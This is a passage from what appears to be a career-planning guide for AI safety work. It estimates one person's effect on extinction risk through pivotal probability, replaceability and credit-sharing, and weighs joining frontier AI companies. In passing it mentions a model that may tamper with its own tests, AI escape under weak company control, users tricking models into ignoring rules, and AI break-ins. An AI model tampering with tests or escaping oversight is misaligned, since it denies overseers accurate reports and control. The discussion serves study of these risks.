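In a product, making any factor ten times smaller makes the answer ten times smaller, so the formula itself doesn't favour one factor over another. But a probability can't exceed 1, which limits how far some of the guesses can be too low. The table changes one guess at a time and gives the result in millionths:

| Factor | Guess | Result if ten times smaller | Result if ten times larger, or at its maximum of 1 |
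|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a useful position | 0.3 | 0.75 | 25 |
| Decision open while she is there | 0.5 | 0.75 | 15 |
| Pivotal probability | 0.02 | 0.75 | 75 |
| Size of the change in risk | 0.5 points | 0.75 | 75 |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 0.5 | 0.75 | 15 |

Pivotal probability and the size of the change matter most, because either could be ten times too low or too high. If both are wrong in the same direction, the result could be as low as 0.075 or as high as 750. These two guesses also have the fewest reference cases. She can learn her chance of getting a job by applying for a few, but nobody has a record of how much past decisions changed the risk of extinction.

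A wide range also raises the average. If she thinks 0.002, 0.02 and 0.2 are equally likely values for the pivotal probability, the average is 0.074, nearly four times her middle guess, and 90% of it comes from the highest value. So she should spend most of her checking time on whether 0.2 is possible.

### The chance that one vote decides an election

Political scientists and statisticians have studied pivotal probability most carefully in elections. Ord, in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, gives a simple lower limit for an election between two candidates. It needs only the number of other voters, *n*, and the underdog's chance of winning, *p*:

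Chance of a decisive vote ≥ 2*p* ÷ *n*

To see why, imagine a graph of how likely each split of the vote is, and assume that it has a single peak. At least one side of the 50–50 mark doesn't contain the peak, and on that side the graph never falls as it approaches the mark. The total probability on that side is at least *p*, because each candidate has at least that chance of winning. The graph at the 50–50 mark must be at least as high as its average over the *n*/2 results on that side, which is at least 2*p*/*n*. In a town with 10,000 other voters and an underdog with a 10% chance of winning, a vote therefore has at least a 1 in 50,000 chance of deciding the result.

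Older estimates of the chance that one vote decides an election varied enormously. By Ord's account, John Banzhaf's 1965 model implied a chance of about 1 in the square root of *n*, the number of voters, which is far higher than 1 in *n*. In 2011 Jason Brennan estimated about 1 in 10 to the power of 2,659 for an American presidential election. Both assumed that every voter chooses at random with the same fixed probability, so the result in a large electorate would almost certainly be very close to the expected one. Banzhaf expected exactly 50%, which made ties look common, while Brennan used a figure like 50.5%, which made them look impossible. Yet in 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, with 2,461,708 voters, came down to a single vote.

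Brennan mistakenly treated a guess about where voters stood as a certainty. A planner makes the same mistake if she hears that a company's leaders lean slightly against a waiting period and concludes that she has no chance of changing the result. If the leaders might lean either way, they are much more likely to be almost evenly divided than she assumed.

Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used polls to estimate the chances for the 2008 presidential election. They multiplied the probability that a state's electoral votes would be necessary to win by the probability that the state would then be tied. The average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, and voters in the four best-placed states had about 1 in 10 million. The forecaster pakremp repeated the calculation for 2016:

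| State | Chance that the state is critical | Chance of a tie if it is | Chance of a decisive vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 4% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Pennsylvania | 17% | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| California | 61% | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 7 billion |
| Wyoming | under 1% | 1 in 300 million | 1 in 30 billion |

California's electoral votes were far more likely than New Hampshire's to decide the presidential election, but a Californian's vote was about 7,000 times less likely to matter, because almost everyone knew who would win the state. Similarly, someone planning a career may change more at a less powerful company or ministry whose leaders are undecided than at the most powerful one, if its leaders have already made up their minds.

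### When ten people decide

Small groups make most of the decisions on the map. Suppose the planner were one of eleven executives voting on the waiting period, and the less popular side had a 30% chance of winning. Her chance of casting the decisive vote would be at least 6% by Ord's formula, which he says also works for committees. If the other ten each tossed a coin instead, they would split five to five about 25% of the time, and her vote would decide the outcome. These estimates could be badly wrong, but both are far higher than one voter's chance of deciding a national election.

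The formula requires the probabilities of the possible vote counts to form a single peak. Ord finds it very implausible that beliefs about an election would have two peaks with almost nothing between them, but two peaks are quite likely when colleagues follow their chief executive. If all ten will vote yes if she favours the wait and no if she opposes it, and she is equally likely to do either, the formula gives at least a 10% chance of a tie when the true chance is zero.

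Alliances also affect how likely each person is to be decisive. *How much does a vote count?* (Gelman and Katz, 2001) proves that if everyone votes at random, the average chance of being decisive is highest under simple majority rule and lower under any system of coalitions. Suppose seven of the eleven executives agree to vote among themselves first and then all back the majority's choice. Each of the seven is decisive when the other six split evenly, which happens 31% of the time. The four outside the alliance are never decisive, so the average across all eleven falls from 25% to 20%. Anyone trying to influence such a group needs to know who belongs to the alliance.

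A formal vote may also decide nothing. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (Gelman, 2024) discusses Ord's formula. In response, a reader imagined an intelligence analyst who learns the day before an election that a foreign state controls the voting machines. Her chance of casting a decisive vote drops to zero, however close the polls are. This can happen in a company without any conspiracy, for example when a safety committee votes on a release that the chief executive has already promised to investors.

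The comparison also leaves out much of what people do in small groups. A voter in an election adds one vote, but an executive can also persuade three colleagues before the meeting or suggest a ten-day wait that both sides can accept. The planner with the test results has no vote, so she affects the decision only if someone in the room finds her results convincing. The best way for her to judge whether they will is to learn about the people involved. If a former employee tells her that two executives are undecided and both want to know whether the new model tampers with its own tests, she can estimate her influence better from that than from any formula.

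### How far a chief executive's decision reaches

The size of the change in risk is just as uncertain, but Anthropic's six-week delay of its next pretraining run can serve as a check on estimates. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The postponement is only about 5–7% of the six weeks because Anthropic's other research continued.

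Waiting periods seem to achieve more, because they apply to every new model. Lifland predicts that a 14-day wait, if kept up while AI research speeds up, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the delay is limited because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

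To turn days into risk, the planner needs one more guess. Suppose that a year's delay would lower the risk by 5 percentage points, and that shorter delays help in proportion:

| Decision | Estimated delay | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | 0.03–0.04 points |
| 14-day wait, Lifland | 2–4 weeks | 0.2–0.4 points |
| 14-day wait, Gould and Bostock | 37 days | 0.5 points |

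Her guess of 0.5 is at the top of this range. If she uses 0.3, her estimate falls from 7.5 to 4.5 millionths. It should probably fall further, because in these models the wait slows whoever is in the lead. If the rival she persuades is behind Anthropic, its wait may hardly affect when dangerous AI arrives.

The pretraining delay is a useful warning to anyone who hopes to change a company from a junior position. An employee who made the delay one percentage point more likely would have postponed dangerous capabilities by an expected 36 minutes. But better security and alignment could lower the risk even if those capabilities arrived no later. A reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in so close a race, but he is measuring how much of its lead the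 company gave up. The planner's formula requires Lifland's measure, which is how much later the danger comes, plus an allowance for the better security and alignment and for any competitors that follow Anthropic's example.

### Whether someone else would have done it

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gives the simple version of the argument. In its example, Sophie could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turns this one down, the charity will hire someone slightly less efficient who saves nine. By taking the job, she therefore saves only one extra life a week. MacAskill used the argument to show that many people could do more good by earning a high salary and donating much of it, since whoever took the well-paid job instead would probably give away very little.

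If the same ratio applied to the planner, her last factor would be 0.1 instead of 0.5. But 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) gives several reasons to doubt that this factor is usually so low. The employer may find nobody else suitable at the same salary and leave the post empty. The person it chooses is its top candidate, and employers who struggle to hire often see a large gap between their first and second choices. The runner-up is also free to do useful work elsewhere. 80,000 Hours apologised for having sometimes presented the simple version of the replaceability argument, which it feared had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including its own.

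The runner-up's next job can matter more than the gap between the two candidates. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, pointed out that replacement happens in a chain, because the runner-up takes a job from someone else, who then does the same. Suppose that without the planner, Ben would get the testing job and Carla would work at a think tank, while a post in a ministry stayed empty. The planner would work outside the field. In invented units:

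| Post | Without the planner | With the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Testing organisation | Ben, 9 | Planner, 10 |
| Think tank | Carla, 6 | Ben, 7 |
| Ministry | Nobody, 0 | Carla, 5 |
| Total | 15 | 22 |

Compared with Ben, the planner adds 1 unit, but the field gains 7 because one more person is working in it. If there were no ministry post and Carla had to leave the field, the gain would be only 2. The gain therefore depends heavily on whether the chain ends with someone filling an otherwise empty post or with someone leaving the field. Because AI safety employers are most short of senior people, a new graduate is more likely to push someone out of the field, while an experienced manager is more likely to fill a post that would have stayed empty.

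The people in the chain may also have different priorities. *Replaceability with differing priorities* argues that someone who takes a job that an equally suitable person would have filled may mostly be advancing the priorities of the people they displace. If Ben goes to work on animal welfare, the planner has in effect added a worker to that cause. She may be glad, but this doesn't lower the risk from AI.

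Nobody can trace the whole chain, so 80,000 Hours suggests asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire her. If it would leave the post empty until spring, her last factor is close to 1 for those months. If it has two other candidates it likes just as much, the factor may be 0.1 or less, plus whatever those people would do elsewhere. If she has already compared herself with the runner-up to work out her pivotal probability, the last factor should be 1 so that she doesn't count the replacement twice.

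### Sharing the credit

When several people contribute to the same result, their counterfactual impacts can add up to more or less than their joint impact. Suppose a company will adopt a safeguard only if one of its engineers builds it and an outside researcher shows that it works. If either is missing, the company won't adopt the safeguard, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100%, and their impacts add up to 200%. Now suppose that two researchers have each shown that it works. The result would have been the same without either one's work, so each researcher has a counterfactual impact of zero.

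The Shapley value divides credit so that the shares add up to 100%. If people arrive one at a time, each person's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which their arrival completes the result. For example, when a result needs an engineer and at least one of two researchers, the three people can arrive in six orders. The engineer completes the result in the four orders where a researcher arrives first, and so gets two-thirds of the credit. In the other two, the engineer arrives first and the next researcher completes it, so each researcher gets one-sixth. On a board of eleven equal voters, each member gets one-eleventh.

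These shares are useful for a funder rewarding a whole team, or for anyone adding up the achievements of many organisations without counting the same law more than once. But they can mislead a person deciding what to do next. If the other researcher will certainly finish the study, the planner should find different work, even though she would get a sixth of the credit for repeating it under the Shapley value. Both researchers might reason this way and leave the study undone. They can avoid this by talking to each other, which is one more reason to ask who is already working on a gap.

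### Checking the estimate against the whole field

A planner can also start with the whole field's effect and estimate one person's share. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures that share in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. One of its models assumes that 100,000 people working on AI safety would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and that each doubling of the workforce contributes equally to that reduction. Under this model, one more career averted 49 microdooms when about 350 people worked in the field, but would avert only about 7 with 2,500 people.

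That is very close to the planner's original 7.5, but the match is a coincidence, since both figures depend on invented numbers. A better test is to add up the effect across the field. If 2,500 people each lowered the risk by 7.5 millionths, together they would lower it by 1.9 percentage points. Anyone who finds that total believable has no reason to call the individual figure absurd, though a person who thinks the field achieves nothing should use a far lower figure.

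The same test applies to a popular argument for joining a frontier AI company. People argue that if these companies have a 20% chance of aligning superintelligence, raising that chance to 20.01% would easily justify one person's career. The arithmetic is right. An increase of 0.01 percentage points is 100 in a million, which would save 800,000 lives in expectation if failure would kill all 8 billion people alive today.

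The argument doesn't show that one person can do it, because a 20% chance of success doesn't determine how much an extra worker would change that chance. If the 2,500 people in the field each added 0.01 points, they would add 25 points in total, and 8,000 more people adding the same amount would raise the chance of success from 20% to 100%. With her other guesses unchanged, the planner would need a pivotal probability of 27% to add 0.01 points.

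A few people could still lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points, because impact may be very uneven. Another model in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* gives 90% of the impact to 10% of the people. The median professional averts 31 microdooms, and someone at the 80th percentile averts 106, which is slightly more than 0.01 points. But the model assumes that 350 people were already lowering the risk by ten percentage points together and divides the credit among them, so it doesn't estimate what a newcomer would add. The value of a 0.01-point reduction isn't evidence that she can achieve it, but she can reasonably hope to if she can name the decision she would influence and the people who would listen to her.

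### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

If a large enough prize can make up for any small probability, the method seems to justify almost anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to reward you with an enormous number of happy lives. You don't believe him, but he can always promise enough lives to outweigh your doubt. The case for work on existential risk can look similar. One reader of the microdooms post started from an estimate that 10^36 people could eventually live in the Milky Way, and calculated that each second of a typical researcher's work might be worth 10^22 future lives. The reader took this as a reason to distrust such calculations, because much research either has little effect or would have been done later by someone else.

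Ignoring all small probabilities would be too simple. In the discussion of Ord's formula, Gelman objected to treating every chance below 1 in 10,000 as too small to matter, because one in a million and one in a billion can lead to different decisions when multiplied by a large number. A rule of ignoring anything below 1 in 100,000 would also imply that each of the 2,500 people in the field should stop work, since each lowers the risk by only 7.5 in a million, or about 1 in 133,000. Yet on these figures, together they lower it by nearly two percentage points.

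A better response is to trust an estimate less when it has less evidence behind it. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2011 that we should combine expected value estimates with our prior beliefs rather than take them literally. Suppose the planner starts out believing that a typical career in the field lowers the risk by about 1 millionth, give or take a factor of 10. She then calculates that hers would lower it by 100 millionths, but the calculation could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. If she converts the figures and their errors to powers of ten and averages the figures, weighting each by one over its error squared, her starting belief gets four-fifths of the weight and her new central estimate is 2.5 millionths. If the calculation were as reliable as her starting belief, the new estimate would be 10 millionths. On this approach, the mugger gains nothing by promising more if the promise becomes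 less believable at least as fast as the reward grows.

She can also check whether the plan still looks good without counting future generations. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, lowering its probability by 7.5 millionths would save 60,000 lives in expectation. Even if that estimate is sixty times too high, the plan would save 1,000 lives, as many as donating $3 million to charities that save a child for $3,000. So her case doesn't depend on people settling the Milky Way. A plan with a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction would fail this test, because it would save less than a hundredth of a life in expectation.

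She also doesn't need to know how many people might live in the future to choose between two ways of preventing extinction from AI, since that number multiplies the value of both. Another reader of the microdooms post liked the unit because people who expect 10^20 future lives and people who expect 10^40 can still agree on which project averts more microdooms. They may disagree for other reasons, such as how long the dangerous period will last. If it lasts a century, there will be many more chances for a catastrophe after one is prevented in 2029, so the same work averts fewer microdooms.

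## Working inside a frontier AI company

Suppose a frontier AI company offers the planner a job managing projects for its alignment team. She would work near the people who make several of the decisions on her map, but she would also be helping the company build the technology that worries her. People who share her concern disagree strongly about whether anyone should take such a job.

### What an employee can do

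Many people who worry about AI join frontier AI companies to do safety research. According to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated August 2024), researchers inside a company may have stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators than they could find elsewhere. Employees can also put safeguards into practice. Someone writing the procedure for releasing a model will do it better if she can talk to the engineers who have to follow it.

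Others advise on the company's decisions, and their advice sometimes affects other companies too. Anthropic wrote a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, and 80,000 Hours thinks it influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar policies within a year. But such gains may not last, since OpenAI had reportedly dismantled its Preparedness team by August 2026.

An employee can also raise the alarm by complaining to managers, going to regulators or the press, or resigning. 80,000 Hours expects that this will often make no difference or even backfire, so it advises against joining a company mainly to change its culture. It also thinks criticism is far more influential when it comes from someone who is very good at their job.

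Most jobs at these companies offer little chance to do any of this. They mainly make the company more successful and speed up progress towards transformative AI. 80,000 Hours puts sales, recruitment, most operations work and research on more powerful models in this group. It recommends avoiding these jobs unless you trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping them. The planner's offer is harder to classify. 80,000 Hours guesses that operations jobs supporting a safety team are often helpful, but it has written little about them.

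### What ten worried people could do

Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* is mostly about a company that is both rushed and unreasonable. The company occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously, though ten of its employees are seriously worried about it. Like many start-ups, it lets staff go ahead with projects without much permission, so the ten can do a fair amount as long as they don't annoy anyone. They have little political capital, and they keep their jobs only as long as the company finds it easier to leave them alone than to fire them.

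Their safety measures therefore have to take few resources and require very little of other teams, although the ten can use methods as complicated as they like within their own team. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's computing power.

Under these limits, the ten could still do what a responsible company would do, on a smaller scale. They could collect concrete evidence of danger, which might make their bosses more cautious, and add safeguards that make the company's AI less likely to escape or cause some other disaster. They could also do alignment research, with the goal of building a model they would be as comfortable as possible trusting with later decisions. Shlegeris thinks that ten very thoughtful people could reduce the company's risk substantially, and he wants every major developer to have at least a few.

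He also expects many more worried people outside the company than inside it, so outsiders should prepare research the ten can use. If one irresponsible company is clearly ahead, more careful companies behind it should perhaps prioritize research the leader could adopt over making their own models safer. If several companies are equally advanced and only some are careless, the worried staff at a careless one should focus on preventing a disaster there. People at other companies can do research that benefits everyone.

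Readers of the essay disagreed about almost every part of this, including how much computing power the ten people would get. One who had argued for 3% reasoned that ten of roughly 1,000 researchers would get about 1% if the company divided it equally. They might get more because some of their requests, such as using models for safety research, would look reasonable to anyone. A commenter with experience at Google lowered the same 1% to 0.3%, arguing that the ten wouldn't need much computing power and that the company would value their work less than other uses of it.

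Another reader thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, whose job was to work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, though the promise is usually remembered as just "20%". If a company's computing power triples every year, a fifth of the original amount is about 7% of the total after one year, 2% after two and less than 1% after three. If the planner's new team is guaranteed a share of computing power, she should ask which total the share is calculated from.

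The difference between 3% and 0.3% may not matter much, since the commenter who gave the lowest figure thought people could do useful safety work with it. That commenter's main objection was that almost all useful work makes some demand on colleagues. Engineers at a fast-moving company get a system just about working and move on, and any later change might break it. Even asking another team for information takes up that team's time. The commenter accepted that checks made after the work is finished might cause little enough trouble, especially if they also produced something the company wanted. Someone else replied that Google's systems are unusually complicated, so safety work might be easier elsewhere.

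Another suggestion was to choose safety measures that improve the product, such as catching users who trick a model into ignoring its rules. These are probably the easiest measures to get busy colleagues to accept. But a group that survives this way will tend to do the safety work that helps sales, which is one of the main complaints of people who think nobody should join these companies.

The ten also need to know what the company is doing. One reader worried that the company might separate its teams, so that the ten would have to persuade someone on a risky project to check it for them. The company might also conclude that worried employees cause trouble and stop hiring them. Or AI might do so much of the work that the leaders could run their most advanced project with a small trusted group. The commenter with experience at Google thought that information would fail to reach the ten even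 if nobody hid it, because this is normal in any fast-moving organisation with more than 1,000 people. They would bet that more Anthropic and OpenAI employees would agree with this than disagree.

Several people also doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would achieve much. At least some of the group would need political skill and a lot of persistence, which one respondent called unusual among people in AI safety. That is a point in favour of the planner's offer, because she may be worth more to the group than an eleventh researcher if she is good at getting another team to agree to something and then making sure it happens.

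How much one person matters also depends on how many others already work on safety at the company. Shlegeris usually advises safety staff not to leave a company that has very few of them, depending on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where many people would try to put reasonable safeguards in place anyway. If each doubling of a safety group lowers the risk by the same amount, losing one person from a group of ten does about 21 times as much damage as losing one from a group of 200.

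### The case against joining

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen argues that safety researchers should expect to do more harm than good by joining OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Ellen doubts that safety methods can ever catch up while other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the world. Ellen adds that techniques for inspecting and aligning models also make them easier to sell, and that research on dangerous abilities can give people ideas for building those abilities.

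In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. 80,000 Hours says that many people consider this an alignment technique and that it has helped to control models. But it has also arguably sped up the whole field, which leaves less time to deal with the remaining risks. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall, but says that which research does so is very controversial.

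Ellen points out that managers can also assign a safety researcher work she never signed up for, and fire her if she refuses. Even if they never do, she will spend long hours with people whose pay depends on the same company, which makes it harder to judge the danger clearly. Some people 80,000 Hours spoke to gave the same warning. The organization thinks a complete change of mind is unlikely, because the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks, but it still counts the influence on employees' views as a downside. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Todd recommends continually questioning one's own motives and stresses the influence of peers.

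Ellen's last objection is that companies use safety work as cover. Attractive research on what happens inside a model helps a company recruit idealistic people, reassure customers and lobby politicians. If so, good safety research could make things worse even if it never improves a product.

Other critics doubt that insiders are in a good position to raise the alarm. Companies guard their most important information closely, so a new employee may not see it. An employee who goes public usually gets only one chance, because the company can then move her away from sensitive work. There may also be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious, so she could keep waiting for better evidence until it is too late. These critics also think she doesn't need the training, because anyone good enough to get a machine learning research job there could probably do good research elsewhere.

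### The replies

The most common reply to Ellen was that the company will fill the job anyway, probably with someone who cares less about safety. A company's beliefs come partly from its staff, so employees who worry about AI risk and argue well may make it more careful. One person went further and defended taking jobs that make AI more capable, because those employees may see developments that the safety team doesn't, and because colleagues find it harder to dismiss an engineer's worries than the safety team's.

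The fact that someone else would take the job is a weak excuse for doing harmful work, though. 80,000 Hours points out that the person a company chooses will probably do the work better than the runner-up, and so do more harm. Ellen also thinks it is too narrow to look at one person's decision, because the companies would lose some respectability if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations all stopped recommending these jobs. A reader asked whether the recommendations make the companies look more ethical, since people know 80,000 Hours for wanting to do good.

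Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in late 2025, has answered the objections in the most detail. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he says he expects Anthropic to be good for the world overall, although he is less sure than he would like. He doesn't think his decision to work there depends on Anthropic being good overall. He knows people at organisations he considers much more likely to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to work there because their own jobs do good.

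Some people think the priority is to restrain AI development, and that outsiders are better placed to do this. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but much of its purpose is to gain time for safety research, which somebody has to do. Employees can also help with restraint, for example by getting the company to share evidence of danger or support regulation. Carlsmith has no real answer to the worry that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent, and he accepts that he is adding to the problem.

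80,000 Hours replied to Ellen that a company job can be the best step for some of its readers, even outside safety. Its review is more cautious about jobs outside safety, and answers the general question with "it's complicated". Its newer page, *What should you do next?*, tells people who work at these companies, or expect to soon, that they have rare influence which "may disappear soon", but it doesn't tell anyone else to join. The page gives three examples from OpenAI. One is about current staff who questioned the company's political activities. The other two are about people who left, so part of the value of a company job may come after it ends: Jade Leung is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project.

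80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. This connection is a reason to get a second opinion from someone without such ties, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

### Putting numbers on an offer

Much of this dispute is about whether a particular job reduces risk by more than it adds by speeding up AI. The planner can compare the two effects using her earlier assumption that a year's delay would lower the risk by 5 percentage points. At that rate, making dangerous AI arrive an hour earlier raises the risk by about 5.7 in a million.

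Suppose the company has 2,000 researchers, and having 1% more of them would speed up its work by 0.3%. Only a third of that speed-up affects when dangerous AI arrives, because other companies influence the date too. One extra researcher who spends two years making models more capable would then bring it forward by about 53 minutes, which adds 5 millionths. The table compares that job with two others, using invented figures in millionths:

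| Job | Risk removed by safety work or influence | Risk added by speeding up AI | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Alignment research that other companies adopt | 7.5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Alignment research that mainly improves the product | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The last two jobs could have the same title and salary, so she needs to find out where the team's past results ended up. If most went into products, Ellen's objection applies to this offer, even if it doesn't apply to every safety job.

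The value of delay matters just as much. If a year's delay lowers the risk by only 1 point, the second alignment job becomes worth taking, with a net reduction of 1.5 points. 80,000 Hours gives one reason delay might be worth less than it seems. If the world's supply of computing power keeps growing while research slows, AI could improve more suddenly later, when it is closer to being dangerous.

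### What staff have changed

The biggest employee revolt at a frontier AI company so far was over who should run it. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, alleging he had been dishonest. Employees threatened to leave, Altman returned and the board was soon replaced. According to 80,000 Hours, he had seemed willing to take the staff to Microsoft, where OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity would no longer have bound them. The staff had great power when they acted together, but they used it to defeat the board, whose job was to hold the company to that mission.

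OpenAI's safety staff had much less success on their own. In the spring of 2024, several senior members of the Superalignment team resigned, citing a lack of support. OpenAI had reportedly not given the team the computing power it had publicly promised, and it dissolved the team after they left. One of the team's leaders, Jan Leike, moved to Anthropic. Fortune (2024) described Anthropic as the main beneficiary of AI workers' concerns about safety, so resignations may have influenced the companies through recruitment, even though they didn't save the team.

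The people who left don't all describe it as a protest. Shlegeris has talked to many people who left AI companies over a lack of caution, and he says most left because they found the work very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. Another person counted about six who criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. One former employee replied that distrust of OpenAI's leaders was a significant reason for leaving, but bad safety policies were not. He added that many of the policies he and other safety staff had pushed for were mostly for show.

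Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their equity. OpenAI dropped the practice after pressure from staff and a public outcry, but 80,000 Hours still thinks a company could put pressure on former staff in other ways.

*Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist, argues that AI researchers have unusual power because so few people can do their jobs. One expert told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. He accepted that a single employee may be unable to stop a release, and that company leaders control the budgets.

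His view looked more convincing by the autumn of 2026. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the most sought-after researchers had pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and repeatedly clashed with their companies over strategy. OpenAI employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI says its policy positions depend mainly on what it sees in its own technology. Other people close to the companies told Curi that executives were also reacting to safety incidents and a political backlash, so it is hard to say how much credit the staff deserve.

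There is better evidence that staff influenced a decision by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Some researchers had openly criticised Leading the Future, a political fund that he supported. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he then told staff he had no plans to give the fund a second $25 million, and called the matter "so much of a distraction". *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe the pressure on him. Later in October, however, 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑* reported a $25 million gift to the fund from Brockman and his wife. That may have been the first donation, but the report leaves some doubt about whether the staff's success lasted.

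The best-known protest at Anthropic came from a capabilities researcher, Jacob Coxon, who had done pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

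*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that within five days, Coxon's thread had 28 times as many views as Leike's 2024 resignation. That fits the claim that people take a warning more seriously when it comes from outside the safety team. But far more people were also paying attention when Coxon spoke, just after a summer in which AI models had broken into real computer systems.

Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building. But less than three months later, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run. Coxon's resignation may have contributed to the delay, along with the petition for "pacing the frontier" that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed, but nobody has shown that either did.

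On 1 October, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety and alignment, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company defended the firings as a response to a breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The three gave their own account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI answered the letter with an internal memo and a public statement.

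Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to inspection. Both say they followed the company's norms while it was still writing the relevant rules. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident, because the company had failed to remove her access, and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press. Outsiders can't tell from the two accounts whether the firings were fair. Either way, Korbak and colleagues worry that remaining staff are now afraid to raise concerns or work with outside safety organisations.

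The same people had also shown how widely an employee's idea can spread. Wang coined the term "pacing", 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition that popularized it, and Amodei used it in the titles of both his essays.

In most of these cases, staff clearly won on matters where the company gave up little, such as exit terms and a political donation. Their record on computing power and the speed of development is worse or harder to judge. Public cases are a biased sample, since nobody reports on the researcher who quietly talks a manager out of a bad release, or on the one who tries and fails. Someone planning a career also shouldn't expect to have a famous scientist's influence. Researchers' power comes from their scarcity, which may not last because AI already does a growing share of their work.

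### Questions to ask before joining

The planner shouldn't rely only on the people who would be her colleagues. Most will be honest, but 80,000 Hours points out that they work there partly because they believe in the company's decisions. It recommends looking for costly evidence of a company's intentions, such as large spending on safety, and giving less weight to its statements. She should also talk to at least two people who have left the team, and ask:

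- **What would I do in the first six months, and who could change it?** Some companies have encouraged applicants for safety jobs to try for other roles during the hiring process.
- **What happened to the team's last three pieces of work?** Somebody may have used them to change a release, put them straight into a product or ignored them.
- **What has the company promised the team, and did it deliver?** A share of computing power or a number of new posts is easy to check with a former employee.
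- **Whom outside the company may I talk to, and about what?** If the job involves working with outside evaluators, she should get the rules in writing.
- **What would I have to sign when I leave, and what would happen to my shares if I refused?** She should have a lawyer read the documents before she accepts.

Freedom to write publicly is easier to negotiate before accepting the offer. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic in advance that he would need approval only for public writing about his work there. He can publish his other views on AI freely if he makes clear that he is speaking for himself, though he keeps the communications team informally updated. He also decided that he would have a strong reason to leave if he couldn't write publicly roughly as much as he wanted.

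### Deciding in advance when to leave

It helps to write down the conditions for leaving before the first day, because a salary, new friends and a sense of loyalty will make it harder to judge them later. Each condition should be something she could observe, with a number or a date where possible. The planner might choose these:

| What happens | What she does |
|---|---|
| For three months, more than half her time goes on products or making models more capable | Asks for her original work back, and resigns if she doesn't get it within two months |
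| The team has less than half of the computing power it was promised for two quarters in a row | Estimates her impact again and applies for jobs elsewhere |
| The company breaks its own written safety rules to release a model | Objects internally, and resigns unless the explanation convinces two friends outside the company |
| A manager tells her to stop raising safety concerns | Takes legal advice and starts to leave |

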